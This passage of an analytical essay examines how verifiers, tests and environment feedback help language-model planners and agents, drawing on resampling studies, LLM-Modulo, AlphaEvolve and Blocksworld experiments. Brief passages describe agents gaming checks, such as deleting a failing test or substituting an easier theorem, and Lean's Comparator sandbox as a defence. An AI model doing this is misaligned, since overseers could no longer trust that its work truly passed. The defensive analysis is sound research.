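By his verifier's law, tasks with these properties are the easiest to train AI on. He goes further and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His explanation is that a neural network learns most when training can make many updates and each one carries a lot of information. His example, which has all five properties, is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones. Google's AlphaEvolve tackled this problem by generating candidates and testing them.

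The law seems right as a tendency, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved them so far, but he adds that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. Benchmarks therefore can't show how much worse AI does on tasks that are hard to check.

Factoring large numbers shows that easy checking isn't enough. Anyone can confirm a proposed factorisation by multiplying, yet much of cryptography depends on nobody having a fast way to find one. A wrong guess gives little hint of a better one. Wei suggests that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems can supply a graded reward, but the average stays at zero if the model never succeeds. His prediction covers only solvable tasks, so factoring doesn't refute it, but this condition also makes the prediction harder to test.

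### What an acting agent needs

Wei's properties describe good training tasks. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), adds that the environment must be resettable so that a new attempt can begin. A deployed agent often cannot reset its environment, so it needs the verdict before it commits to an action.

The verdict should also be independent of the agent. Suppose 30 of an agent's 100 plans are wrong and its checker accepts one wrong plan in ten. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it accepts about 3 of the 30. But if half of the wrong plans come from a misreading that the checker shares, it may accept all 15 of those, plus one or two of the others.

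Even an independent check is unreliable if the agent can alter it, for instance by deleting a failing test. The check also has to test whether the agent did what the person wanted, which is the hardest requirement to meet.

The table applies all nine properties to eight common signals. A compiler turns source code into a form that a computer can run and rejects code it cannot translate. A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. "Low noise" here means only that the same candidate would get the same verdict again, which is a narrower meaning than in Wei's list. The last row covers systematic mismatches.

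| Property | Compiler | Type checker | Test suite | Proof checker | Simulator | Search result | Human reviewer | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Varies | Yes |
| Speed | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Varies | Yes | No | No |
| Scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | No | No |
| Low noise | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Varies | No | No | No |
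| Graded reward | No | No | Yes | No | Often | No | Yes | Yes |
| Before commitment | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | If asked first | No |
| Independent of the agent | Yes | Yes | If others wrote it | Yes | If others built it | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Agent cannot alter it | Mostly | If settings are locked | If files are locked | If isolated | If isolated | Mostly | Agent may mislead | Agent may mislead |
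| Matches what the person wants | Barely | Barely | Partly | If the theorem is right | Partly | Partly | Often | Partly |

Two of these signals need a further step before they can verify anything. A simulator shows what would happen, but something still has to compare that outcome with the goal. A search returns text, but the model itself usually judges whether the text supports its claim, so the check is only partly independent of the model.

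The automatic checks do well in most rows, but the compiler and type checker are weakest in the last row. Human reviewers are strongest there, because a person who knows what they want can notice that a correct-looking program solves the wrong problem. But human reviewers are slow and expensive, and two of them may disagree. A sale is evidence of what customers will pay for, but it comes after the agent has made its offer, and the same offer might fail with the next customer. The verdicts in Premise 2 are cheap and independent, but a signal can be both and still fail on timing, tampering or the match with what the person wants.

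### The specification gap

The specification gap is the difference between what a check tests and what the person wants. It can exist even when the verifier makes no mistakes. For example, VAL has this gap whenever the PDDL leaves out something that matters.

*PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the PDDL itself. In one test domain, where rings are stacked on pegs, language models often write plans that move a ring while another lies on top of it. If the PDDL omitted the rule against this, VAL would accept such a plan. The system therefore has another language-model agent compare the plan with the original English description and suggest corrections to the PDDL. This agent doesn't see the PDDL, so it is less likely to copy the omission. But both models read the same English text and could misread it in the same way.

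Mathematics is a purer case. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that software can check. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who cared about these problems first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

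Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Aristotle solved this weaker version within hours. Harmonic's Boris Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture on the website, and even somewhat stronger. If both are right, the mismatch was between the written problem and the one Erdős had in mind, which no proof checker could detect. Quanta Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, had to work out the most sensible version of several problems that Erdős had stated unclearly.

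The proof checker was still sound, because it accepted a correct proof of the theorem it received. Lean's safeguards also account for the possibility that a valid proof proves the wrong theorem. The Lean documentation describes a tool called Comparator for high-risk cases, such as proofs from unaligned AI. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates any malicious code. It then rechecks the proof outside the sandbox and confirms that it proves the trusted theorem. This stops an agent from substituting an easier theorem, but a person still has to state the intended theorem correctly.

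A test suite can have the same gap even when every test in it is correct. Suppose an agent writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. Tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 all pass, but the function is wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year. The suite is sound for the requirement "correct on these three years" but not for the one the person cares about. Agreement between two web pages can mislead in another way. If both copied a claim from the same source, the second page adds almost no evidence, because it would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true.

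### Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the appeal of feedback comes from the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Wei's examples include Sudoku and questions from the BrowseComp benchmark, which may require searching hundreds of websites to answer but take far less effort to check. He adds that preparation can widen the difference. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to check, and good test cases make some coding problems similarly easy to check. Preparation can help even when nobody knows the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open as of August 2026, each with a Lean statement that software can use to check a proof.

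Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify that a site like Instagram works. This is true only of the parts a layperson can see, such as whether photos load. They can't see whether the site leaks passwords or would crash with a million users.

He gives counterexamples of his own. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and understanding someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

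The theoretical version of the claim that verification is easier than generation comes from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this doesn't apply to problems outside the class. The post gives the example of programs that halt, or eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

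This comparison is a little unfair, because the producer can choose an easy program while the checker has to handle any program. A checker could accept only programs that obviously halt or come with a proof that they halt. Such a checker is sound but incomplete, which is often good enough. For example, it is hard to tell whether a very large number is the product of exactly two primes, but easy if the producer supplies the primes.

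The strategy works less well when a requirement covers every possible case. Someone who claims to have found a security hole can demonstrate it, and the demonstration is easy to check. But no single demonstration can establish that a program has no security holes, because that claim covers every input an attacker might try. Many requirements people set for agents are of this kind, such as making a change that breaks nothing else.

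Whether producing an answer is harder than checking one also depends on the question. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved that finding true statements about a program and checking proposed ones are equivalent problems when the possible statements form a finite set. Intuitively, a program that can check every statement on a finite list can find the true ones by going through the list. This equivalence concerns what a computer can do at all, and going through a long list may still take far more time than checking one statement.

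Even where checking is easier, a model that retrieves its verdicts gains nothing from a short checking procedure, as the sceptics argue against premise 1's critics. Kambhampati and colleagues add that there is no reason to expect useful criticism from a model whose training data contained correct answers but no corrections.

The argument is right that the advantage does not transfer automatically, but models can acquire one in other ways. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model that scores answers using the probabilities it assigns to them can become a verifier while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by at most a constant factor. If that chance starts at one in a billion, tripling it makes no practical difference. In one of the paper's experiments, a small model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (round trips that visit every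 point of a network once) without learning to produce them.

Something similar happens when a task requires only recalling facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and when training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state it before the ability to confirm it. So checking a fact can be easier than stating it even when both require only recall, perhaps because answering yes or no demands less than producing a name.

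These models were not dependable checkers, however. When Davidson and colleagues retrained them on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A model like this would fail to catch the old answer as a mistake after the update had made it wrong.

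## What a verifier adds to an unreliable generator

Davidson and colleagues' models would make poor verifiers, but Premise 3 holds that an unreliable generator with a good verifier can solve problems that the generator can't solve alone. Simple probability shows how much a verifier can add, and how much of that benefit is lost when it makes mistakes or checks too late.

### Many attempts and a perfect verifier

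Suppose a model has probability p of solving a particular problem each time it tries, and that its attempts don't influence one another. A perfect verifier checks every attempt and returns a correct one if there is any. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right once in 100 tries (p = 0.01) solves the problem 63% of the time if it gets 100 attempts, and 95% of the time if it gets 300. But if p is zero, more attempts don't help, because the verifier can only pick out correct answers that the generator has produced.

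If a verifier rejects half of the correct answers, the model needs twice as many attempts on average, but whatever the verifier accepts is still right. Extra attempts become useless only when the verifier rejects nearly all correct answers, as GPT-4 did in graph colouring.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models attempt maths and programming problems up to 10,000 times each, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct was tested on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, where each project's own tests decide whether a change works. It solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time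 solved 43%.

Extra attempts could also be cheaper than a better model. With the same agent software, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite with five attempts per problem, for about $11 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one attempt per problem, for $51.

The Pythia models came close to the case where p is zero. None of the eight solved a single competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. With a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, a model would have solved about 63% of the problems.

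The experiment also shows how much of the gain depends on having a verifier to pick out correct answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of maths problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose one answer without a verifier, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

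The formula applies to one problem at a time, so putting an average success rate into it gives answers that are far too optimistic. If the DeepSeek model had a 15.9% chance per attempt on every SWE-bench problem, it would have solved over 99% of them within 30 attempts. It solved only 56% in 250 attempts, so it must have had a good chance on some problems and almost none on others. A verifier makes success nearly certain on problems the model sometimes solves, but helps very little on those it almost never solves.

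### When wrong answers pass

Now suppose the verifier still accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, for example, 10,000 attempts contain 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts all 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of what it accepts is correct.

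More attempts make the system more likely to return an answer but don't improve this figure. After 100 attempts, the system has almost certainly accepted an answer, which is wrong about 83% of the time. With a perfect verifier, the same 100 attempts would give a correct answer 63% of the time and no answer otherwise.

Whether a false-acceptance rate of 5% is low enough depends on p. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct when p is 0.01, the verifier can accept only about one in 900 wrong answers. When p is 0.3, it can accept about one in 20, or 5%. So a weak generator needs a much better verifier than a strong one does. This is a problem for premise 3, which is most interesting when the generator is weak.

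Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks. They used the few tests that came with each task as the verifier, then checked whether the accepted programs worked by running a much larger set of tests that other researchers had already written. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so a faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed.

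Weaker models had a larger share of faulty programs among those that passed the original tests. For several of these models, a program that passed was less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt without any tests. No number of attempts could therefore bring them up to GPT-4o's level with those tests as the verifier. The formula predicts some of this even if every model's faulty programs are equally likely to pass, because weaker models write more of them.

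Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose as the models made more attempts, even though the formula doesn't include the number of attempts. This is again because problems differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so the later attempts all go to hard problems, where an accepted answer is much more likely to be wrong.

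A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model faces 100 easy problems with p = 0.5 and 100 hard ones with p = 0.001, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers. The system returns the first answer that passes. Each correct answer is worth one point, and each wrong one costs a point:

| Attempts allowed per problem | Correct answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Points |
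|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 | 43 |
| 4 | 91 | 23 | 68 |
| 50 | 97 | 96 | 1 |

Four attempts is the best choice here, even if attempts are free. The next 46 add six correct answers and 73 wrong ones.

When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. If the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. Wrong acceptances rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, for which many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain the difference.

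This result also casts some doubt on the 56% in the SWE-bench experiment. Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if a change passed the project's tests, so the figure includes any faulty changes that the tests missed. Stroebl and colleagues point out that nobody can see this kind of error when the same tests select and grade the answers.

### Checking each step

For tasks with many steps, the timing of the verifier's checks also matters. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the model gets each step right with probability 0.8 if the earlier ones were right. It gets the whole plan right with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If the verifier checks only finished plans, the model needs about 87 full attempts on average, which is more than 1,700 steps. If the verifier checks each step and the model redoes the ones that fail, each step takes 1.25 attempts on average, so the whole plan takes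 about 25 step attempts.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Verify to Amplify*. Without step-by-step checks, the chance of a fully correct solution can shrink exponentially with its length. Checking each step means that even a generator that is usually wrong at each step can produce correct solutions with high probability. The steps can also come from different generators, such as one model that is good at the calculus in a proof and another that is good at the geometry, as long as at each step at least one of them has a reasonable chance of being right.

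The figure of 25 depends on the strong assumption that the verifier rejects every step from which the model can no longer finish. Checking only that each step is legal doesn't guarantee this. In Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, pushing a box into a corner is legal. If the corner isn't a target square, the puzzle becomes impossible, though the player can go on making legal moves forever. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark on their definition, where they write that each step in planning should be both feasible and helpful.

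The cost of missing dead ends can be large. Suppose that half of the model's bad steps are illegal and the other half are legal but lead to dead ends:

| What the verifier checks | Steps the model has to write, on average |
|---|---|
| Finished plans only | 1,735 |
| Whether each step is legal, then the finished plan | 234 |
| Whether each step is legal and leaves the goal reachable | 25 |

A legality check is still useful because it removes most of the work. But the last row requires answering reachability questions, and Qwen3.5-27B did badly on those in Huang and colleagues' tests. This problem doesn't show up in Blocksworld because the hand can reverse every move.

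Step-by-step checks also make the verifier's mistakes less damaging. If a verifier checks only finished plans and accepts 5% of the wrong ones, about 19% of the plans it accepts in this example are correct. If it instead checks each step and accepts 5% of the bad ones, about 78% of the finished plans are correct. Bad steps are much rarer than bad plans, so a verifier that checks steps has fewer chances to accept something wrong. These figures assume that the verifier's mistakes are independent, which would not hold if it missed one kind of dead end every time.

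Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, compared the two approaches in an experiment. While a model writes out its reasoning, their system regularly uses a second copy of the model to extract the moves or conclusions so far, and has a program check them. The system interrupts the model only if the program finds a mistake. It then throws away what the model wrote after the point it checked and lets the model continue from there with an explanation of the error. The researchers compared this with running the same checks only on final answers, allowing up to four attempts in both cases:

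| Task | Final answers checked | Intermediate states checked too |
|---|---|---|
| Following a path through a maze | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Working out where places are on a map | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Writing code for a stated specification | 64.0% | 76.5% |

The comparison slightly favours intermediate checks, because the system allows up to five corrections within a single attempt. The gains are also far smaller than a factor of 70. This is expected, because an end check wastes a lot of work only when the model usually fails, and this model already solved most of the problems.

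All of this assumes that a verifier exists. When nobody can write one, developers can train one on examples, but ensuring that it never accepts a bad step can greatly increase the number of mistakes it makes while learning. Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules for judging a step, and the learner has to find the right one from its mistakes. If it is allowed both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, it can follow the majority of the remaining rules and will make at most about ten mistakes. If it must never accept a bad step, it has to reject any step that any remaining rule would reject. Balcan and colleagues show that in the worst case each wrong rejection rules out only one rule, so the learner may need 1,023 of them. In the family of rules they use to prove this, allowing a single wrong acceptance reduces the total to one mistake.

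### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati's group built its proposal around verifiers that people write or approve in advance. Kambhampati and colleagues describe LLM-Modulo as a loop:

1. The language model receives the problem and proposes a plan. It may first help the user fill in missing details of the request.
2. Reformulators translate the plan into the form that each critic needs, such as a timeline or a list of formal actions. A language model can do most of this work.
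3. The critics check the plan. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether the actions are possible or the cost is within budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

The controller can also prompt for a different kind of plan if the model keeps producing similar ones. People help build the critics and clarify the problem, but they take no part in the loop, so that they don't end up doing the planning.

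*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from travel planning. A user asks for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for under $1,400. GPT-4o mini returns a plan with flights, meals and a room. One critic finds that the room requires a longer stay, and another finds that the breakfast on day three is invalid or missing from the data. The controller sends both findings back to the model with the old plan, and the model writes a new one.

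The system's soundness comes from its hard critics, so no matter how unreliable the model is, it can't make an accepted plan wrong, except in the translation step. If a model mistranslates the plan, the critic may approve something other than what the system will carry out.

The loop still depends on the model to propose a valid plan. GPT-4 solved about 34% of ordinary Blocksworld problems on a single attempt with one worked example, and 82% within 15 rounds with VAL as the critic. The same change raised its success rate from about 14% to 70% on Logistics problems, but only from about 4% to about 10% on Blocksworld problems with misleading names.

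Travel planning was a tougher test because the requests are in ordinary English and there are many constraints. Kambhampati and colleagues report that the best prompting methods had solved just 0.7% of one set of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that ten rounds with critics multiplied the baseline score by about six. Gundawar and colleagues then tested newer models on that benchmark and three other scheduling tasks, again with ten rounds:

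| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full travel plans | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Routes through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics helped in every case, but even with ten chances and accurate feedback, both models failed on about three-quarters of the travel requests (first row), which people can reportedly solve every time. On the hardest routes, with ten cities, GPT-4o went from 0 to 6 correct out of 200 and GPT-4o mini stayed at zero. GPT-4o improved greatly on the routes as a whole, but without critics it scored lower than the smaller GPT-4o mini (6.2%), so something other than planning ability, such as the format of its answers, may have held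 it back.

When this system fails, the user usually gets no plan, which is much better than getting a wrong one. Gundawar and colleagues say that every plan the system returns is guaranteed correct, but this is true only in the sense that the critics accepted it. The critics came from the benchmarks' own scoring code, so the experiment could not reveal errors that this code does not check for. In the third task, for instance, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic they describe checks only that each meeting fits the schedule and the location.

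The scoring code could also make the opposite error of rejecting correct solutions. For the meeting-time task, it recognised only one solution to each problem, although some problems had several. The researchers had to correct this incomplete verifier before using it.

Writing the critics may not take much work, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote critics that performed as well as the existing ones after small fixes. But a model can only write critics for rules it knows. Bhat and colleagues had a model turn the rulebook of a simulated phone company into checks on a customer-service agent, which raised the agent's score from 32% to 42%. When the researchers studied some of the agent's runs and added rules missing from the rulebook, the score rose to 71%. For example, one task required a top-up of exactly 2 GB of data, while the rulebook only set 2 GB as the maximum. Adding checks based on each customer's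 request brought the score to 88%. Most of the improvement therefore came from working out what to check, though rules drawn from benchmark runs may not transfer well to real customers.

### How much the explanation matters

The LLM-Modulo loop gives the model two things, which are more attempts and an explanation of what went wrong. Stechly and colleagues tried to separate their effects. They ran GPT-4 with a sound verifier for up to 15 rounds and varied how much it learned after a failure. In some runs the model saw its past attempts with every error, or just the first error, or only the news that it was wrong. In others, it saw nothing and simply received the original prompt again:

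| Task | One attempt | Told only that it was wrong | Told the first error | Told all errors | Same prompt, 15 times | Same prompt, 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

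In three of the four tasks, the explanations made little or no difference. Asking the same question again worked about as well, and with 25 attempts it did better than any kind of feedback. Allowing 25 attempts is a reasonable comparison because feedback makes each prompt longer than the last, while the repeated question stays the same length. Taking the most common of 15 answers without a verifier barely helped in any task. The gains came mostly from generating many answers and having a reliable verifier pick the right one.

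Ordinary Blocksworld is again the exception. GPT-4 gained 47 points from feedback on the first error, but only 28 from repeating the prompt 15 times, and ten more attempts added only four. With 100 problems per task, a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4 could apparently use the information that the hand was not empty, but not when it was expressed as a lack of "harmony". So an explanation seems to help only if the model understands the problem well enough to use the explanation.

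Explanations mattered more in later results. When Gundawar and colleagues told GPT-4o mini only that its meeting time didn't work, it did consistently worse than when they told it why. Naming just the first problem worked about as well as listing them all. They had set the model to give its most likely answer each time, so its attempts varied less than GPT-4's would have to for repeated sampling to help. An explanation may then be needed just to get a different answer.

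In Bhat and colleagues' maze task, the first piece of feedback raised the model's chance of a correct answer from 0.40 to 0.88. This is consistent with newer models making better use of criticism, but doesn't prove it, because the model and the task are both different.

A program can also act on the verdict in the model's place. In one version of the travel system, the controller deleted any room that a critic rejected, so the model could not choose it again. GPT-4o's score rose from 21% to 36%, while GPT-4o mini's hardly changed. Each deletion made a wrong plan less likely, whether or not the model could identify why the room was unsuitable.

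### Search with a score

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, take this combination of generator and verifier furthest. Kambhampati and colleagues cite FunSearch as an example of the kind of system they propose, because an external program evaluates the language model's guesses. The model writes small programs, the evaluator runs and scores them, and the best ones go into later prompts to be improved.

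Searching with an evaluator differs from repeatedly asking the same question because the chance of success changes during the search. Suppose a solution needs 20 separate improvements, and the model finds each one in 1% of its tries. The chance of finding all 20 at once is too small for any practical amount of sampling to succeed. If the evaluator recognises each improvement and the system keeps it, the search takes about 2,000 tries. The score works like a step-by-step check, but nobody has to define the steps in advance.

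When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it reported results on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution to about three-quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. It fit 11 identical hexagons into a larger one with sides 3.931 times as long as theirs, down from the previous best of 3.943. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

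These cases strongly support premise 3 because the results don't depend on trusting the model. Anyone can confirm the multiplication method by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the ordinary definition. Most of the model's attempts were wrong, but they only wasted computing time.

The evaluator must be sound, but the method also needs it to give graded scores. If it returned only pass or fail, the system could not tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt and would be reduced to repeated sampling. Following the scores can still lead the search to a solution that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. The evaluator cannot detect this because it scores only the candidates it receives.

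## Whether seeing the result of each step improves planning

AlphaEvolve gets a score for every candidate, but most agents get only state feedback. After a move in Blocksworld, for example, they see where the blocks are but not whether the move helped.

State feedback could help in two ways. If the agent doesn't know the rules or layout of its environment, it has to learn them by acting and seeing the results. If it already has a full description, as in Blocksworld, it could work out each state itself, but feedback saves it the work. That should help a model like GPT-4, which correctly worked out the state after a series of actions only about a third of the time.

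### The act-and-observe loop

In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced the loop that most agents now use. The model writes a thought, takes an action and reads the environment's response before writing the next thought. In AlfWorld, the simulated household, the best run of this method succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best run without written thoughts.

That comparison measures the value of the thoughts. It can't show what the observations contributed, because both versions received them. An agent could hardly do these chores without observations, since it has to open cabinets to find out which one contains the spray bottle.

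Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, questioned the value of the thoughts as well. A ReAct prompt contains two worked examples, and the researchers changed what these examples showed:

| Model | Thoughts between actions (ReAct) | All thoughts at the start | Thoughts with no useful content | Examples with two failed actions |
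|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 30% | 53.3% |

The three OpenAI models did better when all the thoughts came at the start, and replacing the thoughts with an uninformative stock phrase did them little or no harm. Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts matters little, but Claude Opus, the best of the four with the original prompt, lost almost half its successes when the thoughts were uninformative. They also found that success fell sharply when the examples showed a different kind of chore from the one the agent had to do, even though the chores share most of their actions, and they take this as evidence of approximate retrieval. The agents saw the result of every action in all of these tests, so the tests did not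 measure the value of state feedback.

### Whole plans compared with single steps

Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, measured it on 102 Blocksworld problems from the planning competition. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, tried each problem in two ways, with a limit of 180 seconds:

- **Whole plans:** The model wrote a complete plan. If a validator rejected it, the model got the original prompt again, with no information about the failure.
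- **Step by step:** The model took one action at a time in a simulator. After each action, the simulator returned the new state, whether the action had worked and whether the goal now held. The model could also ask for a list of legal actions, review its history, start again or submit a full plan for validation.

| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
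| Haiku, whole plans | 65 | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
| Haiku, step by step | 68 | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 87 | 15 | 0 | none |

Acting step by step solved three more problems than the whole-plan method and used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem. The whole-plan method already had a reliable verifier and repeated attempts, so the three extra problems are what state feedback added.

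Even this small gain may be due to chance, because Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once per problem. Whole plans solved at least four problems that the step-by-step method didn't, so the step-by-step method must have solved at least seven that whole plans didn't. If the two methods were equally good, the step-by-step method would still lead by 7 to 4 or better about 27% of the time.

Which method solved more problems also varied with difficulty, in no clear pattern. In one band of ten hard problems, the step-by-step method solved two and planning all at once solved five. But of the 15 problems that Fast Downward failed to finish, the step-by-step method solved four and planning all at once solved two. One of those four needed a plan of 186 actions.

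Observing each state didn't lead to shorter plans either. On the ten easiest problems, plans made step by step averaged 15.8 actions, and plans written all at once averaged 14. Both methods often found shorter plans than a version of Fast Downward that keeps shortening its plan until time runs out. Göbel and colleagues suspect that Haiku recalled good solutions to a very familiar kind of puzzle when it could, and that feedback helped little when it couldn't. They didn't test this by disguising the names in the puzzle, so it remains a guess.

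The time limit may also have hidden some of the benefit. Each action takes a separate exchange with the simulator, and the run that produced the 186-action plan took close to two minutes. The whole-plan method typically made 15 attempts before failing. An agent working step by step on a long problem would have had time for far fewer, so some of its 28 timeouts may be due to slow interaction. A larger model might also make better use of the feedback.

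### The missing verdict on progress

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback the agent received. They call it "self-assessed", unlike compiler errors and failed tests in programming, which come from outside the model.

This description is only partly right. The simulator calculated each new state, rejected illegal actions and reported when the goal held, and a validator checked the finished plan, so none of this depended on the model's judgement. The model had to judge for itself only whether it was getting closer to the goal.

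The model's judgement of its own progress was sometimes badly wrong. It gave up on six problems as unsolvable, although it solved four of them when it wrote whole plans. The hand in Blocksworld can undo every move, so any consistent goal can always be reached.

A verdict on progress is harder to supply than it sounds. The obvious method is to count how many parts of the goal the agent has achieved, but the three-block tower shows why this fails. The goal is A on B and B on C, and C starts on top of A. After unstacking C and putting it down, the agent can stack either A on B or B on C. Both choices achieve one of the two subgoals after four actions:

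| State after four actions | Subgoals achieved | Actions still needed |
|---|---|---|
| B on C, with A on the table | 1 of 2 | 2 |
| A on B, with C on the table | 1 of 2 | 6 |

To tell these states apart, a program has to estimate how many actions remain. Classical planners use such estimates to guide their search, so a simulator that gave this feedback would be doing part of the planning. This is a problem for premise 2, that environments provide verdicts with little computation. In Blocksworld, it takes little computation to check whether a move is legal and whether the goal holds, but judging whether a legal move brings the goal closer may require a planner.

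Göbel and colleagues suggest adding such an estimate to the simulator's feedback, which would test their explanation directly. Their comparison with coding agents is not a direct test, because programming differs from Blocksworld in many other ways, including how much of it appears in models' training data.

### Agents that go round in circles

State feedback may even make planning worse. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) studied the Tower of Hanoi in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255.

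The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moved one disk at a time, blocked illegal moves, and returned the new position. The models could also see their full history. Success still collapsed as the number of disks grew, and did so with fewer disks than when the models wrote out all the moves at once.

The models often got stuck in loops, returning to an earlier position and repeating what they had done there before. With eight disks, they reused an earlier continuation about 40% of the time. A forgiving environment therefore does not guarantee that a clumsy agent will eventually reach the goal. An agent that moves at random will get there, but one that keeps repeating the same moves never will. The tool did not block the repeated moves because they were all legal.

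Su and colleagues argue that the models followed their most likely pattern of behaviour, which succeeded only when it happened to match the solution. This may be true, but the comparison has another explanation. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is widely published, so a model that writes all the moves at once can reproduce it, an advantage the researchers acknowledge. Moving one disk at a time may have removed this advantage without making the models worse at reasoning.

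The evidence is also limited. Su and colleagues tested only two models with the tool, neither in its reasoning version, and ran each trial once on a single puzzle. They didn't vary the randomness of the models' output, although more randomness might have broken some of the loops.

### Tools that test a whole plan

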